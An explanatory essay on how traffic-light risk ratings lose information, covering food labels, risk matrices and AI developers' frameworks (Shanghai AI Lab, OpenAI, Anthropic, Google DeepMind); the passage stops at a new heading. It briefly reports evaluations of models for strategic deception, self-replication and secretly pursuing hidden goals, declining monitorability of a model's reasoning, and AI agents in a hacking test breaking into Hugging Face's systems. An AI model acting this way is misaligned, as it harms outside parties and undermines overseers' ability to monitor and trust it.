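# Why three-colour risk ratings lose information and invite gaming

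## Coloured risk ratings and how they are applied to AI models

A three-colour risk rating sorts things into green, yellow or red according to how much danger someone has measured or judged them to pose. The British usually call the middle colour amber, and many people call the system a traffic-light rating. Food regulators, emergency planners and building inspectors use these ratings or similar ones. Since 2023, companies that build large AI models have also used them to sort models by how much harm they could do or help someone else do. Some schemes use words or numbers instead of colours, and most have two to five levels.

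The label on the front of British food packets is one of the simplest coloured risk ratings. Since 2013 the UK government has recommended that food companies print the amounts of fat, saturated fat, sugar and salt there, each against a coloured background. For fat in solid food, green covers up to 3 grams per 100 grams, amber covers more than 3 grams and up to 17.5, and red covers anything higher. A pie with 17 grams of fat per 100 grams therefore gets amber, while one with 18 grams gets red.

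Green, amber and red form an ordinal scale, a set of labels with an order but no defined distance between them. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens introduced the term in 1946, partly to specify which arithmetic makes sense on each kind of scale. A red label means more fat than an amber one, but it doesn't show how much more, so you can't average two ambers and a red. A band is the range of underlying values that receive the same label, and a cut-off is the value at which one band ends and the next begins. Three colours need two cut-offs. For fat these are 3 grams and 17.5 grams, and amber covers the band from just over 3 grams to 17.5.

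A chemist can measure the fat in a food, and the colour then follows from comparing that number with a cut-off. Ratings of AI models rarely rest on such a measurement. Their cut-offs are mostly sentences describing something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and a group of people has to decide whether the sentence is true of the model. A capability threshold is a cut-off, often worded this way, at which an AI developer says it will require stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a model can do, such as limits on who may use it, filters on its answers, and protection of its weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) against theft.

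### Four things a colour can stand for

Two schemes can use the same three colours to mean different things. The food label describes a property of a product. It stays the same until the recipe changes, and it doesn't require anyone to act, so shops sell plenty of food with red labels.

Other schemes describe a current state of alert. In 2002 the US government introduced a terrorism warning system with five colours, from green up to red, and it dropped the colours in 2011. The rating applied to the whole country, and officials raised or lowered it as their view of the threat changed. The World Health Organization had a six-phase pandemic scale when swine flu appeared in 2009, and it moved to phase 6, the highest, that June. The phases tracked how far a virus had spread between people and regions, but newspaper readers could easily have missed that they did not track how ill it made people.

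Biosafety levels, numbered 1 to 4, specify the laboratory practices, equipment and building features required for increasing degrees of containment. At level 1 people work on open benches, and at level 4 they wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves in airtight cabinets. Biologists rate the organisms themselves on a separate scale of risk groups, also numbered 1 to 4, according to the danger to an infected person and to the wider community. The two numbers often match, but they can differ because the containment required also depends on what people are doing with the organism. The US National Institutes of Health put the virus that causes Covid-19 in risk group 3, yet US guidance let laboratories run routine diagnostic tests on patients' samples at biosafety level 2 and called for level 3 when staff grew the virus.

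A colour can also record a decision already taken. After an earthquake in California, inspectors post placards on damaged buildings: green where people may go in, yellow where they may use only part of the building or enter only for a limited purpose, and red where nobody may enter. A red placard closes the building for now but does not require the owner to demolish it.

Ratings with these four meanings fail in different ways, which is the main reason to keep the meanings apart. A property label is wrong if the measurement was wrong, and an alert level is wrong if conditions have changed since it was set. A containment level can fail because the protection doesn't work or is too weak for what is inside. A placard that records a decision is still accurate even if the decision was bad. Ratings of AI models tend to mix several of these meanings in one word.

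### Shanghai AI Lab's green, yellow and red zones

Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institute in China, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, developed the AI scheme closest to a traffic light. The fullest public application of the scheme is the lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025). A green model poses manageable risk, and its developer may deploy it routinely while continuing to monitor it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is red, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough.

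Two lines separate the zones. A red line is an intolerable outcome. A yellow line is an early warning, which the lab ties to a threat scenario, a specific way an AI system could help cause that outcome. The researchers draw the lines by considering the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability together, so in principle a model's zone depends on more than its test scores. For example, the ability to find mistakes in a laboratory protocol is an enabling capability, a person who wants to grow a pathogen is a threat source, and an online service with weak filters is a deployment environment that gives that person access to the model.

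The researchers tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025, from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, in seven areas of risk. For cyber offence, they set the models "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to get into a server and find a hidden piece of text, and asked them to go from analysing a vulnerability to a working attack without help. For persuasion, they measured how far a conversation with a model shifted the opinions of people or other models. Self-replication meant an AI agent copying its own weights and code onto another machine and getting the copy to run without human supervision.

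No model was rated red in any area. None crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or for uncontrolled AI research, the lab's name for a model that appears to follow its assigned goal during development while secretly pursuing another. For self-replication and strategic deception, most models were green, but some reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, were yellow. Most models were yellow for persuasion.

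The lab was "unable to rule out" that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and said that a firmer answer would take detailed threat modelling. This result fits poorly on a three-colour scale because none of the colours means "undecided". The lab gave no zone to the seventh area, collusion between AI agents, because it treats collusion as a risk of whole systems, which cannot be judged from the capability of a single model.

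The green zone for cyber offence was wide enough to include both the smallest Llama model in the study, which scored 19.8 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, and OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 91.8. Newer models got gradually worse safety scores on cyber offence but were still rated green.

The Shanghai zones are designed to work almost like decisions, because each colour comes with an instruction about deployment. In the July 2025 study they worked more like food labels. Companies had already released all 18 models, and the lab could not make OpenAI or Meta deploy anything more carefully because of a yellow rating for persuasion. The zones would work fully as designed only if a developer applied them to its own models before release.

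Version 1.5 of the same report, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (15 February 2026), assesses five areas instead of seven. It adds harder cyber scenarios and examines models persuading other models, as well as agents whose behaviour goes wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. It does not cover biological and chemical risk, so it leaves the question from 2025 open. The underlying framework has since reached version 2.0.

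### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI now uses fewer risk levels than it did at first. OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework as a beta that December, with four levels: low, medium, high and critical. The company rated each model separately for cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In the last category, a low-rated model was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A medium-rated model gave real help to experts. A high-rated model could enable someone with basic training in the field to create a threat, or help an expert create a new one. The critical level covered, among other things, a model that could run the whole production process without human help.

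Each model was to get two ratings per category, one before OpenAI applied its safeguards and one after. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or below. A model rated high before safeguards could therefore still be deployed if refusals, filters or a restricted list of users brought its rating down to medium. But a high rating before safeguards also required OpenAI to harden its security, to prevent anyone from stealing the model and running it without the safeguards.

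In April 2025 OpenAI removed its low and medium ratings, which it said had played no part in its actual work, and kept two named thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability as significantly increasing existing routes to severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Critical capability opens a new kind of route to severe harm, without a ready precedent. The categories also changed, to biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The scheme still has three bands, like a traffic light, because models below High form an unnamed band of their own.

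At the High level, the requirements depend on the category. Biology and cybersecurity require security controls plus safeguards against misuse before outside release. Cybersecurity also requires safeguards against the model itself misbehaving when OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. Self-improvement requires only security controls. At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" in every category until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

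The April 2025 version also dropped the rating after safeguards. High and Critical now describe what the model can do, and a committee called the Safety Advisory Group judges separately whether the safeguards are good enough. The group starts from automated tests, and OpenAI sets in advance the score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. The group also weighs other evidence, can ask for deeper study by outside experts, and makes a recommendation that the company's leadership can accept or reject.

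OpenAI first used the top level in 2026, for a model called Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. Before resolving the question, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and monitored every use of the model as an agent. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. In one of the tests it cited as evidence, experts had Astra attack a hardened web browser. The model found unknown flaws and chained them into an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

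Two days later OpenAI released it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, lists the added protections, such as training against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and automatic monitoring whenever the model uses tools. Access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions was more restricted than access to the model as a whole. Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI may release a Critical model once it judges that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The label describes the model's capability, which the safeguards don't change, so it doesn't mean "too dangerous to release".

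It is harder to say how much the label itself slowed anything down. That summer, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: the early evidence about Astra, and an incident unrelated to Astra in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Some of the delay would probably have happened whatever the rating was.

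### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took the name and numbering of its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) from biosafety levels. Like biosafety levels, ASLs describe protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, defines an ASL Standard as a set of technical and operational measures. Separate capability thresholds describe what a model can do, and they play the role that risk groups play in biology. When a model reaches a threshold, Anthropic has to apply the matching standard. ASL-3, for example, requires stronger defences against theft of the model's weights and against people using the model to make weapons of mass destruction.

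The distinction mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to its new model Claude Opus 4 without having determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Anthropic could do this as a precaution because ASL-3 is a set of safeguards, much as a laboratory might handle an unidentified sample under level 3 conditions until it is identified. If ASL-3 were a degree of danger, applying it would have meant making a claim about the model that the company could not support.

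An ASL number reports what Anthropic has done to protect a model, and only indirectly how dangerous the company thinks the model is. People still speak of "an ASL-3 model", as they speak of "a BSL-3 virus", partly because of the scheme's history. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original policy of September 2023 defined levels of capability together with the protections each would require, so a reader could take the number for either. The practical danger is that someone compares an ASL number with an OpenAI level as if both measured the same thing.

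The levels have since become less central. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, has chapters on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and published risk reports with outside review. Its notes on ASLs are in an appendix. The policy had reached version 3.3 by 26 May.

### Google DeepMind and the open-weight framework

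Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate Critical Capability Levels for dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation, with no overall scale. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists the framework as version 3.0, dated 22 September 2025. A model that reaches one of these levels could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took countermeasures, so it should have security and deployment measures suited to that level. A model has either reached a level or it hasn't, so each level is a single cut-off between two bands. The rating describes the model itself. Written thresholds with safeguards attached are now common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists policies from twelve developers.

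In 2026 Concordia AI returned to the three colours, this time with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adopts the red and yellow lines from version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework and examines what the zones can still mean for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Under version 2.0, a developer manages a yellow model by checking who its users are, restricting its inputs and outputs, and overseeing where it runs. The developer can't apply these controls to a downloaded copy, and others can remove the model's safety training with a small amount of further training.

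The colours change meaning when a developer plans to release a model's weights. Green allows full release, but only if the risk stays acceptable for modified versions, including those with safeguards deliberately removed. Yellow allows a staged or restricted release: access for vetted researchers, downloads for approved users, or use through the developer's own servers while it considers releasing the weights. Red suspends release. If a model turns out to be red after its weights are public, the developer cannot recall it, and any response has to come from others who host, use or defend against it. Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as a staged release. Vetted security partners had it first, wider access followed, and the company published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

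The paper also argues for lower cut-offs for open-weight models than for closed ones. A company that runs its model on its own servers can rate the system as people will use it, with monitoring and refusals in place. An open-weight developer has to rate the most that a well-resourced group could get from the weights with further training. The same capability can therefore be rated green in a hosted model and yellow or red in a downloadable one.

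They add a fourth consideration, societal resilience, to the Shanghai lab's three. It means how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. On their account, a model crosses a threshold when the other three together exceed what society can absorb, so the same model could fall on either side depending on, say, the state of cyber defences when its developer releases it. That makes the colour partly an alert level as well as a decision about release. This is a sensible aim for a rating, but they leave the weighing to holistic judgement, so two careful developers could easily assign different colours to the same model.

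The table sets the main schemes side by side.

| System | Levels | What is rated | What the label triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK food label | 3 colours for each nutrient | Grams per 100 grams of food | Nothing; the shopper decides |
| Biosafety levels | 4 | Protection in a laboratory | The level is itself the list of required measures |
| Shanghai AI Lab zones | 3 | A model, in each area of risk | Green: routine deployment. Yellow: stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Red: suspension |
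| OpenAI, December 2023 | 4 | A model before and after safeguards, in each category | After safeguards: medium or below for deployment, high or below for further development |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | 2, plus an unnamed band below | What a model can do, in each category | High: security controls and, in most categories, safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Anthropic ASLs, 2025 version | Numbered upward from 1 | Sets of safeguards | The level is itself the list of required measures |
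| Google DeepMind | Separate thresholds for each danger | What a model can do | Security and deployment measures for that threshold |
| Tse and colleagues, open-weight zones | 3 | Release of a model's weights | Green: full release. Yellow: staged or restricted release. Red: no release |

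## How much information is lost when a score becomes one of three colours

On a British food packet, sugars are labelled green up to 5 grams per 100 grams, amber above 5 and up to 22.5, and red above that. The Department of Health's *Guide to creating a front of pack (FoP) nutrition label* (2016) sets these cut-offs, and the NHS's *Nutrition labels and sugars* still gives patients the same ones. A cereal with 5.1 grams therefore gets the same colour as one with 22.5 grams, more than four times as much, while cereals with 22.5 and 22.6 grams get different colours. Risk analysts use the term range compression for giving the same label to very different quantities. The red band, which runs from 22.6 grams to pure sugar, compresses the range as much as the amber one.

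Makers round sugars to the nearest gram when a food has 10 grams or more per 100 grams. The cereals with 22.5 and 22.6 grams would then both declare 23 grams, but they would have different colours if the maker worked out the colours before rounding. A second rule gives red to any portion over 100 grams that contains more than 27 grams of sugars, whatever the amount per 100 grams. A 400-gram portion of dessert with 7 grams of sugars per 100 grams contains 28 grams, so it gets red, and a shopper can't tell from the colour which rule applied.

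The label loses some detail before anyone chooses a colour because it counts total sugars. A plain yoghurt with 9.9 grams of sugar gets amber, although all of that sugar comes from milk.

The British label keeps most of the information its colours leave out, because it also shows the grams and the percentage of an adult's daily intake. The Department of Health tells shoppers to use those percentages to choose between products of the same colour. The losses described below are for a colour shown without these figures.

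### Counting what a colour keeps

The loss can be measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Two bits can pick out one of four possibilities and three bits one of eight, so picking one of n possibilities takes log2 n bits. Three colours can therefore carry at most log2 3, or about 1.58 bits. The rounded gram figure for sugars can take nearly 190 values, so it can carry up to about 7.5 bits.

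A three-colour rating carries at most 1.58 bits per case on average, and it reaches that maximum only when the colours are equally common. The average is the sum of each colour's share of cases multiplied by log2(1/share).

Measuring lost information in bits ignores how far apart the scores are, so confusing 5 grams with 6 counts the same as confusing 5 with 60. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, reflects these distances. We can find the fraction of the variance that a set of colours keeps by replacing every score with the average score of its colour, then dividing the variance of these averages by the variance of the original scores.

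The statistician David Cox (1957), in *Note on Grouping*, asked where to put the boundaries between a small number of groups to keep as much information as possible, and gave numerical answers for a normal distribution (the bell curve). For three groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, symmetry puts the cut-offs at −c and +c and the middle group's average at 0. The best c is halfway between the averages of neighbouring groups, so that each score falls in the group whose average is closest to it. This gives c = 0.61. Each outer group then holds 27.0% of cases, with an average 1.224 away from the centre, so three well-placed colours keep 2 × 0.270 × 1.224² = 0.81, or about 81%, of the variance. Two groups keep 64%, four keep 88% and five keep 92%, so each extra level adds less.

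An 81% share is higher than most critics of traffic-light ratings would guess, but it depends on cut-offs that put nearly half of the cases in the middle and about a quarter at each end. People who rate risks usually want yellow to be unusual and red to be rare. The next table uses cut-offs at 1 and 2 standard deviations above the mean.

| Colour | Share of cases | Average score | Variance kept (share × average²) | Bits (share × log2(1/share)) | Chance that two random cases both get it |
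|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, below 1 | 84.1% | −0.288 | 0.070 | 0.210 | 70.8% |
| Yellow, 1 to 2 | 13.6% | 1.383 | 0.260 | 0.391 | 1.8% |
| Red, above 2 | 2.3% | 2.373 | 0.128 | 0.124 | 0.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.46 | 0.73 | 73% |

These colours keep 46% of the score's variance and 0.73 bits of information, less than half the maximum for three colours. Two cases picked at random share a colour 73% of the time. If both cut-offs move up by another standard deviation, the colours keep 13% of the variance and 0.16 bits, and 96% of random pairs share a colour.

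Red and green labels give very different amounts of information, which the averages hide. With the cut-offs in the table, a red label gives log2(1/0.023), or about 5.5 bits, while a green one gives a quarter of a bit. That is reasonable for an alarm, which should be silent most of the time, but it is a poor way to tell ordinary cases apart, and most cases are ordinary. In an extreme example, the Shanghai lab's July 2025 results for cyber offence, all 18 models got green, so the colours didn't separate any of the 153 possible pairs.

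Some of the detail lost when a test score becomes a colour is only measurement error, but three colours also discard about a fifth of the score's information about true ability. Suppose that error makes up a tenth of the variance in scores, and that true ability and error both follow normal curves. The score then accounts for 90% of the variation in true ability, and three colours with the best cut-offs account for 81% of that, or 73%. If error makes up half the variance, the score accounts for 50% and the colours for about 40%. The noisier test has less information to lose, but the colours discard the same proportion of it.

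A colour also leaves out how sure the rater was. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) points out that one label can't express uncertainty that covers several bands, and that it makes uncertainty covering a small part of one band look as wide as the whole band. The Shanghai lab's result for biological risk is an example of the first problem.

### Likelihood and severity on one grid

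So far each colour has stood for one number, but many organisations rate a risk by combining two, how likely an event is and how bad it would be, on a grid called a risk matrix. The likelihood determines the row, the severity determines the column, and the cell where they meet gives the colour. Here is a common layout, with both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1 and cut-offs at 1/3 and 2/3.

| | Severity low | Severity medium | Severity high |
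|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood high | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Likelihood medium | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Likelihood low | Green | Green | Yellow |

Risk here usually means likelihood times severity, the harm to expect on average. A hazard with likelihood 0.35 and severity 0.68 falls in the cell for medium likelihood and high severity, so it gets red, and its risk is 0.35 × 0.68 = 0.24. A hazard with 0.65 for both falls in the middle cell, so it gets yellow, but its risk is 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42. Anyone who deals with reds before yellows will deal with the smaller risk first.

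A small increase in risk can also move a hazard on the grid straight from green to red. A hazard with likelihood 0.33 and severity 0.66 is green. If its likelihood rises by 0.01 and its severity by 0.02, together and at steady rates, it passes through the point where four cells meet and turns red without first turning yellow, although its risk has only risen from 0.218 to 0.231.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony (Tony) Cox found that typical matrices can "correctly and unambiguously compare" fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can give identical ratings to very different risks and rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He added that severity is partly a matter of judgement when the consequences are uncertain, so two users can give opposite ratings to the same risk.

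*Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains why the geometry of a risk matrix makes these errors unavoidable. On a plot of likelihood against severity, points with the same risk form a downward-sloping curve, because risk is the product of the two and likelihood has to fall as severity rises to keep that product constant. The edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical, so the curve can't follow them. It cuts through cells, and points with equal risk end up in cells of different colours.

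Cox set three modest conditions for a risk grid. Every red point should carry more risk than every green point. A risk that moves from green to red as its likelihood and severity rise together should pass through another colour. Equal risks should get the same colour as far as possible, at least at the two extremes. In a grid that meets these conditions, no red cell can share an edge with a green one or lie in the bottom row or the left-hand column. Such a grid also needs at least three colours, which is a point in favour of three over two.

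Only one three-colour layout of a 3×3 grid meets all the conditions. The bottom row and left-hand column are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow. This layout makes both hazards in the worked example yellow, which removes the reversal only by no longer separating them. Other reversals remain: a hazard with likelihood 0.33 and severity 0.99 is green with a risk of 0.33, while one with 0.34 for both is yellow with a risk of 0.12.

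If hazards are spread evenly over this grid, 5/9 of them are green, 3/9 yellow and 1/9 red. The colours are certain to rank two randomly chosen hazards correctly only if one is red and the other green, which happens about 12% of the time (2 × 1/9 × 5/9). In 43% of pairs the colours match. In the remaining 44% one hazard is yellow and the other isn't, and the colours usually rank them correctly, but not always.

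### When the colours do worse than a coin toss

Cox's harshest finding is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" for hazards whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes his example, a 2×2 grid in which likelihood equals a fixed number minus severity.

Colours can rank hazards in the wrong order when likelihood falls as severity rises. Suppose the two always add up to 0.75, and risk is likelihood times severity. The cut-off is 0.5 on both scales, so two lows make green, two highs make red, and one of each makes yellow. A hazard with severity and likelihood both at 0.375 is green, with a risk of 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.7 and likelihood 0.05 is yellow, with a risk of 0.035. Every green hazard has a risk of at least 0.125 and every yellow one has less, so the colours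 get every comparison between a green and a yellow wrong, while a coin toss would get about half of them right. If likelihood and severity always rose together, the colours would never reverse two hazards.

This matters because severity and likelihood often move in opposite directions. People work hardest to prevent the worst events, which makes those events rare, while minor mishaps keep happening.

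Vatanpour and colleagues tested the idea on twelve infections that a patient in Canada could catch from donated blood. They took frequencies mostly from reports on donors between 1987 and 1996, judged the severity of each disease, and placed the infections on a grid with four colours. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). The grid showed range compression, with green covering risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. But the colours put no pair of infections in the wrong order. The Epstein-Barr virus, which was yellow, had a calculated risk of 90, well above anything in green.

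The researchers got reversals only after adding four made-up infections, generated from a curve they had fitted to the real data. Two of these were rated yellow with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus with a risk of 3 was rated green. So Cox's problem is possible with realistic numbers, but it didn't occur among the actual infections. This is a weak test, because it covered only twelve hazards and none were in the top two colours. The researchers concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them.

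Krisper repeats an example from Cox in which the risk grid in a US military standard, MIL-STD-882C, gives a higher rating to the machine that spills less fuel. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably count as frequent, but an ounce is a negligible spill and 10 pounds is at least a marginal one, so the first machine gets Medium and the second High. Over a week the first spills 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

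In the oil industry, the top category of a risk matrix can cover a very wide range of losses. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises work by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, who examined 30 industry papers that used risk matrices. In a typical scheme, the top category starts at a loss of $20 million and also includes a loss of $50 billion, which is 2,500 times larger and about the scale of BP's after the Macondo blowout. Most of the papers also coloured their grids inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. The three engineers found that small changes to the cut-offs often changed how the risks ranked.

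Users of these grids seem to notice that the colours lose information, because they write numbers inside them. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army grid in which each cell has a colour and a score. The three red cells score 3.8, 4.0 and 4.4. Each score is 0.4 times the likelihood rank plus 0.6 times the consequence rank. Ordinal scales don't support this arithmetic, so the scores make the grid look more detailed without restoring the lost information.

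### Merging several colours into one

A system with several dangers gets several colours, and eventually someone wants to combine them into one. The international standard on risk assessment techniques, as quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, warns that risks on a matrix cannot be added up and that no particular number of low risks equals a medium one. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* says that a matrix takes safety issues one at a time, so it doesn't help anyone see the total exposure, and that an analyst can lower the ratings by splitting an accident into several.

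Splitting a risk in two can lower its rating on the common grid above. A ship fire with likelihood 0.5 and severity 0.5 is yellow. If an assessor lists it as two accidents, an engine-room fire and a galley fire, each with likelihood 0.25 and the same severity, both are green, even though the ship is as likely to catch fire as before.

Averaging the colours doesn't help. Suppose one AI model is yellow in two areas, and another is green in one and red in the other. If green, yellow and red count as 1, 2 and 3, the models tie. If they count as 1, 2 and 4, the second model looks worse, and if they count as 1, 2.5 and 3, the first does. All three numberings respect the order of the colours.

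The usual way to combine colours from several areas is to take the worst one as the overall rating. This rule requires only that the colours have an order, and it keeps one red from being hidden by four greens. If any single danger could be catastrophic, it is a sensible rule for deciding whether to stop and look harder, but it discards a lot of information. Five areas with three colours each have 3⁵ = 243 possible profiles, of which 1 is green overall, 31 (2⁵ − 1) are yellow and 211 are red. If every profile were equally likely, the five separate colours would carry 7.9 bits of information and the overall colour only 0.6.

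Adding areas also makes the overall colour more likely to be red. Suppose each area independently has a 70% chance of green, 20% of yellow and 10% of red. With five areas, the overall colour is green only 17% of the time and red 41% of the time. With seven, it is red 52% of the time, though no single danger has become worse. The overall colour therefore depends on which areas are included as well as on their ratings. If someone merged the Shanghai lab's 2025 results in this way, most of the models would be at least yellow because of persuasion alone, and the overall colour would not show that all of them were green for cyber offence.

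Scores from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, illustrate the problem well. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he recalled how he would have rated GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's model of November 2023, on the company's original four levels, with 1 for low and 4 for critical. He gave it 2.1 for cybersecurity, 1.7 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, 1.5 for persuasion, 1.8 for autonomy and 2.2 for dangers nobody had thought of yet. He counted 2.1 and 2.2 as medium and 1.5 and 1.8 as low, so his cut-off was about 2.

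If a model's overall rating is its worst label, GPT-4 Turbo is medium. So is an imaginary model that scores 2.9 in all five areas, just below high in each. Another imaginary model, with 3.0 for cybersecurity and 1.0 for everything else, is high, so it ranks above the second model. Some people would defend that order, since the jump to high might matter more than any difference below it. But a reader who sees only "medium, medium, high" doesn't have the scores needed to judge whether they are right.

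Mowshowitz put a question mark after his own score of 1.7 because he had too little information. OpenAI's scale had no equivalent way to show uncertainty.

### AI progress inside a band

Mowshowitz produced these scores to explain what he would miss after OpenAI dropped its low and medium levels. He accepted the case for dropping them, because every model OpenAI would build was at least low, nearly every decent one was already medium, and everyone had agreed that medium models could be released. But the lower levels had helped people think about how models differed, and had prompted them to ask how dangerous medium was and what might change that. His decimals are one reader's impressions, so the gap between 2.1 and 2.2 means very little, but the gap between 1.5 and 2.9 would mean a lot, and the 2025 framework puts both of those scores in the unnamed band below High.

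The same thing happens at the higher ratings, where the stakes are larger. On Mowshowitz's reading of the 2025 framework, a model is High for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the search for vulnerabilities. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish given only a general goal. The two thresholds are far apart, and he worried at the time about how quickly a model might get from one to the other.

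OpenAI rated successive models High for cybersecurity until September 2026, when Astra became the first to be rated Critical, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). The models had been improving all along, but anyone who followed only the ratings would have seen no change for months and then a sudden jump, because the rating changed only when a model reached the next cut-off.

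A model that goes well beyond Astra can only be rated Critical again. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and fixing security flaws. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* calls it "a major leap in security research", but there is no rating above Critical to reflect that leap. An oil company has the same problem when it rates everything above $20 million as catastrophic.

A capability label also leaves out whatever it was never meant to measure. InfoQ reports that Astra's system card, the document OpenAI published about the model's testing, describes a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. That could matter as much as the model's hacking skill to someone deciding how far to trust Astra inside a company network, but the label Critical doesn't cover it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 70 pages on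 alignment, monitoring and other matters before its chapter on the Preparedness ratings. People who read the card can find much of this detail, but headlines and summaries mostly give only the label.

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, describes one way to reduce a model's test results to a single level. Testers run the model several times on tasks of increasing difficulty and plot its success rate at each level of difficulty. The curve typically starts near 100%, falls through a middle zone and ends near zero. The testers choose a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and the model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses that rate. Irregular acknowledges that this loses nuance but argues that decisions often need one number.

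Models with the same level can differ greatly. One model might solve nearly every task up to difficulty 6 and then fail abruptly, with 10% success at difficulty 7. Another might solve half the tasks at difficulty 3 and decline slowly, also reaching 10% at difficulty 7. Both get level 7. An attacker who needs a tool that works the first time would much prefer the first model. One who can try a thousand times may not care, which is presumably why Irregular suggests a success rate as low as 10%. Converting the level to a colour would lose even more information.

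### Whether the lost detail changes a decision

Losing detail does no harm if no decision depends on it. A shopper whose only rule is to avoid foods with more than 22.5 grams of sugar needs one bit of information, red or not red, and the exact figure wouldn't help. Cut-offs that keep 46% of the variance can still serve this shopper perfectly. This is the basis of the general case for having few levels. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, used a version of it in reply to Tony Cox, arguing that any tool gives the same rating to some risks that differ, and that the risk matrix was never meant to decide how to allocate resources.

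This answer is right when one person makes one decision and the cut-off is in the right place for that person. Wall works through an example of the cost of earthquakes over 20 years. Someone who regards any cost above 20, in the example's units, as a loss should conclude that the risk is significant and look for ways to reduce it. For someone whose reference point is above about 27.8, the risk is not significant, although the earthquakes and costs are the same. A colour chosen by the first person would mislead the second, who could correct it only with the underlying figures. AI ratings have many users with different stakes, including the developer, its customers, governments and people who defend computer networks.

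Talbot also concedes a lot with his point about resources, because organisations do use colours to share out resources. If a company has ten red risks and money to fix three, the colours can't help it choose, even though this is when it most needs to tell a $20 million loss from a $50 billion one.

Timing is the more serious problem for AI. Suppose a developer needs six months to build the safeguards required at a score of 80 on some test, and its models gain about two points a month. It has to start when the score reaches 68. If yellow runs from 50 to 80, the label is the same at 51, when there is plenty of time, and at 79, when it is far too late. A warning line at 68 would fix this, and the yellow line in the Shanghai scheme is meant to work that way. But the right place for the line depends on how fast models are improving and how long the safeguards take to build, and both change. A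 developer that has the score can recalculate its start date every month. OpenAI and other developers have such scores for their own models, so the loss of information matters most to outsiders who get only the label and have their own defences to prepare.

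## Why results cluster just below a cut-off

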